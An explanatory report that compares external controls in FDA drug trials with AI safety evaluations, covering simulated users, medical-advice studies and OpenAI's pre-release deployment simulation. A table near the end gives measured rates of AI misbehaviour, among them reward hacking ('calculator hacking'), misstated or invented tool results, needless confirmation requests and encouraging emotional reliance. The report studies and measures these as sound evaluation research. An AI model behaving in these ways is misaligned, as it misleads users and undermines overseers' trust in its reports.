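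External controls are particularly weak evidence that two treatments are equally good or equally safe. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) advises against using them to show that one drug is no worse than another. If a new drug harms 2 more patients in 100 than the old one, but the external baseline overstates the old drug's rate of harm by 2 points, the study will show no difference. According to E10, similar rates of side effects in two groups are reassuring only if the study would have detected a harmful drug. An AI developer who reports that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one is making this kind of claim.

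The UK's medicines regulator takes a similar view. In draft guidance, the MHRA (2025) says it is more likely to accept external controls when a randomized trial would be unethical, infeasible or very slow, or when the expected effect is large enough to outweigh possible bias. It prefers a randomized trial supplemented with external controls over a trial that has only external ones. Pocock proposed a statistical model for combining randomized and external controls, and the FDA has issued draft guidance on the related Bayesian methods (McCool, *FDA draft guidance clarifies use of Bayesian methods in clinical trials*).

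The FDA does not appear to have finalized its 2023 guidance, which AgencyIQ's *Regulators, stakeholders weigh in on external controls for oncology trials* describes as still in draft. In June 2026 the agency issued another draft, under which one persuasive trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough to show that a new drug works, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Data on a disease's untreated course could count as confirmatory evidence where that course is well known. External data could therefore support more approvals, but in a secondary role.

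### Choosing the control before seeing the results

In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA tells companies to settle the external control group and the analysis before the trial begins, rather than finish a trial without a control group and then look for one. Taking the control group from a completed trial whose results are already known is a particular concern, especially if that group did unusually badly.

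Suppose a company can choose among five historical control groups. Each group's survival rate differs from the true rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, roughly the typical error in the childhood cancer trials. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the five rates will be about 12 points too low on average. A company that picks this group after seeing all five can make a worthless drug look about 12 points better than no drug, even if every number it reports is accurate.

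E10 suggests the opposite approach when no single control group is clearly the most suitable. Researchers can use several, and conclude that the treatment works only if treated patients do substantially better than the control group with the best outcomes. In the same example, this would set the baseline about 12 points too high on average, so the researchers would miss many modest benefits but rarely approve a worthless drug.

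The FDA also expects companies to list every data source they considered and explain why they rejected the ones they didn't use. It recommends an audit trail that shows who analysed which data. These rules matter even more for simulated baselines, because an evaluator can produce a new baseline in an afternoon by changing the simulated users' instructions. An evaluator who tries 20 versions and reports one has far more freedom to choose than a company with five old trials. E10 acknowledges that researchers can't always choose a control before its results are known, since many results are already published. They can still write down in advance the rule they will use to choose.

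### Target trial emulation

Target trial emulation is a method for planning an observational study as if it were a randomized trial. Suppose a chatbot developer added a safeguard to its website in March and to its phone app in April. An analyst who wants to estimate the safeguard's effect from the March logs would take these steps:

1. Write the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question. This trial would assign distressed adults to the chatbot with or without the safeguard, and count how many come to harm within 30 days.
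2. Apply the trial's entry rules to the records. The analyst keeps adults who showed signs of distress in March.
3. Sort people by the treatment they began with, which here depends on whether they used the website or the app.
4. Start follow-up at the same point for everyone, when they meet the entry rules and begin one of the treatments. Here that is the first message that shows distress.
5. Match or weight the two groups on characteristics recorded before that point, such as age and past use. This step takes the place of randomization.
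6. Compare the outcomes as the protocol specifies. If a real trial exists, check the estimate against it.

A mistake in the starting point can create immortal time bias, as in the transplant comparisons. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study that emulated a trial on when to start dialysis. Like the trial, the emulation found almost no difference in mortality, while conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the result. The FDA's 2023 draft notes that a heart attack gives both groups a clear starting point but that a gradual worsening of symptoms may not. Distress that builds over several weeks poses the same difficulty.

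As in any matched comparison, the fifth step can't correct for differences that the logs don't record, such as loneliness.

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led from Harvard, tested the method on drug trials. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss used insurance claims to emulate 32 trials, two of which were still under way. The researchers registered their protocols, chose their measures of agreement in advance and kept an audit trail that the FDA could inspect, according to the health policy centre Duke-Margolis (2022).

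The correlation between the emulated effects and the trials' own results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0.93 in the 16 trials whose design the claims data could match closely. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues later linked much of the disagreement to three features that claims data capture poorly: treatments that began in hospital, trials that took patients off their existing drugs at the start, and drugs that took a long time to work.

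These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The project selected trials that looked feasible to emulate, and the researchers compared the 16 closest matches with the rest only in an exploratory analysis after the fact. Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed a broader set of 106 emulation-trial pairs and found a correlation of only 0.58. The correlation was 0.83 in the 62 pairs with closely matched designs, so a close match seems to help a great deal.

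A correlation is also a poor measure of the size of the errors, since it can be perfect even if every emulation exaggerates the effect by the same factor. Wang, Tang and colleagues found no such general exaggeration, but in about one pair in six the emulated ratio was more than 30% below or more than 43% above the trial's. If chance were the only source of disagreement, about 95% of pairs should have agreed within statistical error. Instead, 79% of all pairs did, and 87% of the closely matched pairs did.

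Every emulation in the review also came after the trial it tried to reproduce, so the analysts could have known the trial's result. The review cites an earlier study of 16 questions where the observational research came first and tended to overstate the benefits of treatment substantially, with an average discrepancy of 31% for mortality. Those observational studies were not designed as emulations, so weaker methods may explain part of the difference. Even so, the most convincing way to test an emulation is to run it before the trial reports its results.

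Even a good record in emulation would not fully validate external controls, because a claims-based emulation draws both groups from the same kind of records. Errors such as missed strokes can then cancel out in the relative effect, but they don't when a trial compares patients its own staff examined every month with patients from a database.

### Disputes at the FDA

Several companies have recently disagreed with the FDA about external controls. In 2024 the agency agreed that uniQure could seek approval for a Huntington's disease gene therapy based mainly on a comparison with untreated patients from outside the trial. In November 2025 uniQure said the agency "no longer agrees", according to the trade publication BioSpace. The FDA now wanted a trial in which control patients undergo sham surgery.

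The company's complaint is understandable because it had planned around an agreement that the agency then withdrew. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, defended the agency to BioSpace. She said the FDA can advise a company while it builds an external control, but can't judge whether the control is acceptable until it has reviewed the whole application.

E10 supports the FDA's position on the science. Huntington's disease progresses over many years and at different speeds in different people, and doctors rate much of the decline by judgement. But this was also true in 2024, so it doesn't explain why the agency changed its mind.

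The FDA refused to approve Biohaven's drug troriluzole, also in November 2025, partly over whether the company had fixed its analysis in advance. The drug was meant to treat spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that gradually destroys coordination. Biohaven had submitted a one-year placebo-controlled study and a three-year study that compared treated patients with patients from outside the study. It argued that the three-year study had met its main and secondary goals. According to Biohaven's press release, the agency objected to possible bias, design flaws, unmeasured confounding and a "lack of pre-specification". Meeting the study's goals is much weaker evidence that the drug works if Biohaven settled important parts of the comparison after it could see the data.

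Two decisions on Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, show how much the outcome measured matters. In March 2026 the FDA approved Denali's drug Avlayah based on a trial in which all patients knew they were receiving it. The drug had cut levels of heparan sulfate, a marker of the disease, by 91% in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Weeks earlier the agency rejected Regenxbio's gene therapy for the same disease, partly because the external controls were not comparable with the trial's patients.

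Denali's result comes close to what E10 requires, because the fall was very large and a laboratory measured it. The remaining doubt is whether patients will benefit, which the FDA judged only "reasonably likely".

### When a concurrent control costs lives

Patients with rare diseases may die while researchers assemble a control group. Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials*, point out that many rare diseases are fatal or progress quickly, and many affect children. They question whether even an observational study is ethical if it delays a trial of a treatment. Sometimes there are also too few patients to divide into groups. For example, in 2010 the FDA relied on medical charts to approve carglumic acid, which treats an enzyme deficiency that affects fewer than ten Americans at any time.

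Ghadessi and colleagues list 16 drugs that the FDA approved with the help of historical controls. For 12 of them, no other treatment existed. The agency has sometimes approved drugs that its advisory panel voted against. One was eteplirsen, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which it approved after a study of 12 patients.

The argument for external controls works when a disease is always fatal without treatment. Suppose 50 children a year are born with such a disease, all of them die within a year if untreated, and a new drug would save half. Each year of delay then means 25 avoidable deaths. A randomized trial with 15 children in each group would have about a 94% chance of detecting the benefit, but seven or eight children in the untreated group would die when the drug could have saved them. Doctors would also learn almost nothing new from the trial,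 because if no untreated child ever survives, a handful of survivors among 15 treated children is already convincing evidence that the drug works.

Now suppose that half of the untreated children survive and the drug raises this to 60%. Each year of delay still leads to five more deaths, but an external baseline that is typically off by 10 points can't show whether the drug works. If doctors adopt it anyway, they may give children a useless or toxic drug for years, as they did with women who had breast cancer.

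The FDA makes a similar argument in E10. It acknowledges that doctors may be reluctant to leave seriously ill patients untreated, but adds that many promising therapies turned out to do little or nothing. When the course of a disease is hard to predict, the FDA prefers to randomize from the first study, before anyone comes to think the treatment works. An independent committee can then stop the trial early if the benefit is dramatic.

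Caution about external controls can also delay effective treatments, as may have happened with Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients. The FDA rejected the therapy in July 2025, and the company's chief executive said its use of an external control was one of the main issues. A later Phase 3 trial succeeded, and a new decision was due by August 2026. If the therapy works, the external comparison correctly indicated a benefit, and patients waited at least a year for confirmation.

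Developers of AI safeguards can face the less favourable version of this choice. In the trial described earlier, with 3,800 distressed users in each group, about 38 people in the control group would come to harm that the safeguard would have prevented. An external control would spare them, but a one-percentage-point error in its baseline would be as large as the safeguard's effect.

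## Do simulated users give the same results as real people?

A developer could spare those 38 people by testing the safeguard on simulated users, since nobody is harmed in a simulated conversation. But the test is useful only if its results are close to those from real users. In customer service and medical advice, AI systems have usually done better with simulated users than with real people, and the size of the gap has varied with the simulator, the task and the person.

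### How a user simulator works

A user simulator starts from a brief that the AI under test cannot see. One brief in τ-bench (tau-bench), a common test of customer-service agents, gives the customer an order number and two wishes: to swap a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has the shop's rules, and tools for looking up and changing orders. The test then runs like this:

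1. The simulator reads the brief and writes an opening message.
2. The agent replies, often after looking something up.
3. The simulator reads the brief again, along with the conversation so far, and writes the next message.
4. The two take turns until the simulator sends a stop signal or the conversation reaches a set length.
5. A program or another language model scores the result. In τ-bench, the agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received all the information the brief asks for.

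Many briefs also include a persona, such as an impatient student or a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the simulator's message at turn t as a random draw from a language model π:

yₜ ~ π(· | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

Here, I is what the user knows and wants, S is the user's writing style, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees the conversation but not I or S. If it could read I, it could finish the task without asking the user anything, and there would be little to test.

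A person with the same brief would also write one of many possible messages. The simulation gap is the difference between a simulated result and the one real users would give. It arises when the simulator's choices differ from a person's, and it can then grow because every message becomes part of H. For example, if a simulated customer volunteers an order number at the start, the agent never has to ask for it, which changes the rest of the conversation.

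### The same tasks with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 American adults to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

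That 14-point gap is the largest of 31, so a typical simulator came closer to the real result. An airline that relied on the top figure would expect the agent to fail 22 customers in 100, but it would fail 36.

The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. It used polite words such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of messages, while people did so in 15.3%. It was also more than twice as likely to suggest another approach (19.1% against 8.4%), where a person might repeat the complaint. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the person typed just a name and postcode when the agent asked, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns.

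This cooperative behaviour probably caused part of the increase in success rates, but a simulator that acts more like people in some ways can still give a worse baseline. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator's style of communication matched people's, and GPT-4o got only 31.5 out of 100. Yet when they grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of just 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between one group of people and another. GPT-5.1 reacted to the agent's mistakes much more as people do, scoring 88.1 out of 100, but the agent's success rates with it were off by 17.2 points.

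Simulated users can also make an agent's performance look worse than it is. Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or behave more like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated briefs rather than to realism. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

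The researchers tried to correct the simulator's faults on 50 of the tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table shows what changed.

| Customer's behaviour | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
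| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages suggesting another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The first two rows moved towards the human figures and the other four moved away. The average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a small initial experiment, and it doesn't rule out that a better prompt could work. But it shows that evaluators can't assume a more realistic-looking instruction will give more accurate results.

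The success rate measured with human participants has limitations too. Participants were playing customers, and someone who has really lost a flight may be less patient. They were mostly native English speakers, held only about three conversations per task, and spoke to a single agent. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played the role badly. A real airline can't screen out confused customers, so the true success rate may be lower than 63.6%.

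τ-bench's scoring is also open to doubt. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those τ-bench scored as successes. Replacing simulated customers with real ones removes one source of error but does not fix the scoring.

### Which simulator, and which people?

The choice of which model plays the user can by itself change an evaluation's result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran one agent, GPT-4o, on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results varied by about 3 points between runs with either Claude model, so chance may explain part of the 9-point spread.

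Changing the simulator is a new way for a baseline to drift. Suppose a company tested last year's agent with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and this year's with Sonnet 4.5. Unless it re-ran the old agent with the new simulator, this year's agent could look 9 points better even if it were identical to last year's.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had sorted tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and took three tasks from each level, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With Americans the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about 5 points below the simulated average, but the errors at individual levels averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60%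 of the time.

Some of the hardest tasks probably reached the bottom level by bad luck, like some of the failures in OpenAI's test set, so the result for these tasks is less damning than it looks. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. Luck can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the level where it occurred was already close to the average.

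The simulated results also matched some groups better than others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated average of 50% almost exactly matched the first group's result but was more than 10 points too high for the second.

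Researchers using a historical control can look up who took part and reweight the results to match a new population. A simulated customer has no dialect or age to reweight by unless the prompt supplies one, and supplying one doesn't reliably help. Seshadri and colleagues found that giving the simulated customer a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the average error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using Kenyan names and Nairobi increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

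Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but in only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and might never learn that customers were confused.

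### A medical study that simulation would have reversed

The most serious example concerns medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

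Given the full description of each situation, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated patients. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the description, and had it consult each of the three models before answering the same questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

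The paper's text reports the control group's advantage as an odds ratio of 1.76 relative to people using AI. The control group's rate, 47%, comes from press coverage in heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. That rate is consistent with the odds ratio, which would put people using AI at about 34%.

| | People using AI | Simulated patients using AI | Real control group |
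|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% | 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | 57.3% | about 43% |

An evaluator who had real results for the control group and simulated the patients who use AI to save money would find that AI raises the share of people who identify a relevant condition by 14 points. In the real experiment, AI lowered that share by at least 12 points. The evaluator would also find a gain of about 14 points for the level of care, where the real groups did not differ significantly.

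With 300 simulated and 600 real answers, the usual 95% interval for the first gain runs from about 7 to 21 points, so the evaluator would have reported a clear benefit. In the earlier notation, e₀ was close to zero and all the error came from e₁. Simulating the control group as well might have cancelled some of this error if simulated patients were also too good at searching the web, but Bean and colleagues didn't test that.

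Simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the fall from 94.9% for the models alone to about 34% for real people using them. The rest probably has to do with how people describe symptoms and what they do with the answers. In 16 of the 30 real conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Even so, the AI mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the real conversations, about twice as often as people then named one. It suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at choosing between them. GPT-4o may well have chosen better when it played the patient, because telling it that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge.

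In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated scores were a poor guide to which situations people struggle with most. They plotted human scores against simulated ones for each situation. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point in simulation matched an extra point with people. The slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. With only ten situations per model and margins of error as wide as 0.51, they could have missed a modest relationship, but not a close one.

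The people in this study were pretending to be ill, and The Decoder points out that someone who really is ill might communicate differently. Participants used the models between August and October 2024, and none was a reasoning model. A current chatbot might ask better questions and help some of the people who left out a symptom. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks, but add that this may or may not help real users. The 26-point error was measured with 2024 models, so subtracting it from the results of a simulation run today isn't justified.

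### Simulated users in distress

Evaluators have the most reason to simulate users when the real ones would be suicidal, delusional or very young. Several research groups have built simulators of such users and checked them in different ways.

*SimAI* (2026) describes long conversations between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three chatbots: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbots' failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, but the psychologists were also simulating users. The researchers say their results describe how the chatbots behave with simulated users, not real patients, and leave a comparison with real conversations to future work.

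For *Lost in Delusion*, two of the researchers, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, rated a sample of simulated messages for distress and delusional content and compared their ratings with the labels the simulator was supposed to follow. A check like this can show that the simulator followed its instructions, but not that a real person in the same state would write anything similar.

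Four of the clinicians who helped with *SAFE-Teen* read ten conversations by two candidate simulators and judged how much each sounded like a teenager. They knew that both were simulated and had no real teenager's conversation for comparison. This could show which simulator was better, but even that one might not sound much like a real teenager.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of a safety test called VERA-MH. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with different levels of suicide risk. They largely agreed on which replies were safe, with a score of 0.77 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and an automated judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Their ratings were mixed on how realistic the simulated users were and how well the conversations reflected the intended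 level of risk and openness. Agreement on how to score the conversations therefore doesn't show that they represent the ones real users would have.

Even a high realism rating may be weak evidence that simulated users resemble real ones. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the same test, warns that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, and that people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A clinician could therefore judge a realistic message unrealistic because no patient would say it in therapy.

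Other simulators aren't meant to represent typical users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six intentions, and instructs the simulated user to send messages likely to draw out an unsafe reply. The conversation ends once the chatbot gives one, or after ten turns. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the resulting failure rate would be a poor baseline for ordinary use.

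None of these studies checked its simulated users against real people in distress. The nearest evidence is in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026), which compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones on 16 subjects, including mental health. The real users were trying to complete a task and were not selected for distress. They wrote about 150 words per conversation, while language models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans.

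That last difference could badly distort a test of a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely to 10% of suicidal users, and a new safeguard prevents every unsafe response to those who state their intention outright. If 80% of simulated users state it outright but only 40% of real users do, the rate of unsafe responses falls to 2% in the simulation but only to 6% among real users. The safeguard would appear to prevent twice as many unsafe responses as it really does, even though the simulated baseline was exactly right and both arms used the same simulator.

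One advantage of simulation is that evaluators can be given the user's full profile, while real chat logs often lack details needed to judge whether advice is safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had evaluators rate the same financial and health advice with and without knowing the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the average safety score fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 once the evaluators knew. Writing prompts that included the details users said they would disclose did not close the gap. Developers can also replay real conversations, which avoids inventing the user's earlier messages.

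### The case for simulators

Dou and colleagues offer the best evidence that simulators can be useful. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing and then rated them. They then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the same assistants. They grouped the ratings by assistant and type of task and compared the two rankings. With a basic prompt, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving each simulated user a detailed profile of a real one, including habits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

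When GPT-4o rated real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83. Simulating the users as well lowered the correlation only to 0.77, which is close to the best the method could achieve. For writing, the correlation fell further, from 0.89 to 0.70.

The writing result may also overstate how well the simulator matches real people. People gave similar ratings to every assistant except the two small Phi-3 models. If people ranked those two last for every type of document, a simulator that did the same and ordered the other seven at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers extracted the profiles from the real conversations, so anyone who wants to use the method for a new group of users must first observe some of them.

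Specially trained simulators may eventually do better. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with thousands of real conversations about coding and writing, using a measure on which 0 means identical behaviour. In coding, two sets of real users differed from each other by 0.028, while the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. HumanLM-opinion, a far smaller model trained to imitate people, nearly matched it at 0.247. Mixing two simulators with complementary habits came closer to real users than either one alone.

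But HumanLM-opinion did very badly in customer service, scoring 46.9 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' overall index of resemblance to people, while the best simulator scored 76.0. A simulator that has passed a check on one kind of conversation needs another check before anyone uses it for a different kind. Waiting for stronger models may not help much, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models outside OpenAI's GPT series were not reliably better at playing people.

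Simulators look most defensible for ranking many AI systems, because the order changes only when the simulator's bias toward one system exceeds the real difference between the two. There is little evidence on how often that happens. In both Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al., people talked to only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulated and real customers would rank several agents alike. Dou et al. compared nine, but all nine date from 2024, and current models may be too close in performance for a correlation of 0.7 to separate them.

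Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller mix of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking holds. Analysts can also use the human results to correct the simulated scores. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, testing 18 assistants on 50 maths problems would cost about $80 with simulated students and $4,800 with real ones. A company that can afford to train a model can afford real users for ordinary tasks like these, but it can't recruit people in a suicidal crisis in the same way.

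## Can a simulated environment predict what a model will do in deployment?

A company with a working chatbot can use its real conversations with distressed users instead of inventing them. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI used to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, keeps the users' real messages and has a new model write only the next reply. When OpenAI checked some of these simulations against what its models did after release, the simulations had usually shown which kinds of bad reply would become more common. But their forecasts of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave exactly like the old one.

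### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe the method. To forecast how an unreleased model will behave, a developer takes these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing names and account details.
2. Cut each conversation off after the sampled message.
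3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any that matter to the list.
5. Have a grader with fixed instructions, here GPT-5 Thinking, decide which replies fall into each category on the list.
6. Freeze the share of bad replies in each category as the forecast.
7. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

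Before GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI could measure how often it misbehaved when continuing conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, but not how often it would misbehave in real use. The first rate is an accurate forecast of the second if the two are equal.

A replay combines users' old messages with a new reply and new grading, but it doesn't include the user's reaction to the new reply.

The earlier replies in a replayed conversation also come from the old model. If a new chatbot slowly fostered dependence over twenty exchanges, a replay might show only its twentieth reply, after nineteen from the old model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

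The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for these.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from "Challenging Prompts", a deliberately difficult test that OpenAI builds from conversations in which earlier models failed. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three model changes. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the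 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

This gap depends heavily on the extremism category. None of the models gave extremist replies to the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not predict a direction for extremism, and Williams and colleagues counted all three cases as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. If we also include the smaller changes, the simulation scores 17 out of 24 and the difficult prompts score 16.

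The three cases fairly count against the difficult prompts, since a test that never detects a problem gives no warning of it. But the simulation also provided little evidence on extremism. It forecast 1.3 extremist replies per 100,000 each time, which is only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so that errors common to both could cancel. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which indicated almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have predicted a fall of about a third. GPT-5.4's real rate turned out to be slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, at 63.4.

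### The old model's rate as a forecast

The simplest forecast, a historical control, is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast. The results did not support it. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

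The table shows eight of the categories, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Kind of bad reply | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
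| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was closer to the real rate in the first three rows, and the old rate was closer in the other five. The last three rows matter most for users in distress. For delusions and self-harm, the two forecasts were so similar that which one was closer could be due to chance. For emotional reliance, both were badly wrong, and the real rate was about three times the simulated one.

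OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. A forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 15 or 7. But for GPT-5.4, using the old model's rates as predictions also gave a median error of a factor of about 1.5, and their worst error was a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

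Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across several models. But some kinds of bad reply are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is a little under 0.9 whether the forecast comes from the simulation or from GPT-5.2's old rates.

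The average score is more fragile than it looks. If q is the observed rate and p the forecast, the score for one category is

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better, and the loss gives common behaviour much more weight than rare behaviour. The simulation was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking and only 2.5 for fabricated facts, but fabricated facts put it further behind the old rates because they are about nine times as common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had a lower loss than the old rates, so the two were close overall.

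Williams and colleagues initially mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This made the forecast from historical rates look much worse than it was, so simulation appeared to beat it on average. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and report the corrected result, in which the historical forecast did better on average.

The team also revised its forecasts. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the results couldn't have guided the changes. But the published figures come from the second set, so they are not strictly forecasts made before release.

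### When is simulation worth the trouble?

Simulation predicted the new real rate better than the old rate did mainly where behaviour changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

That pattern is partly built into the comparison, because the old rate is by definition a good forecast only when the rate changed by less than 1.5 times. Developers also can't use the pattern before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change.

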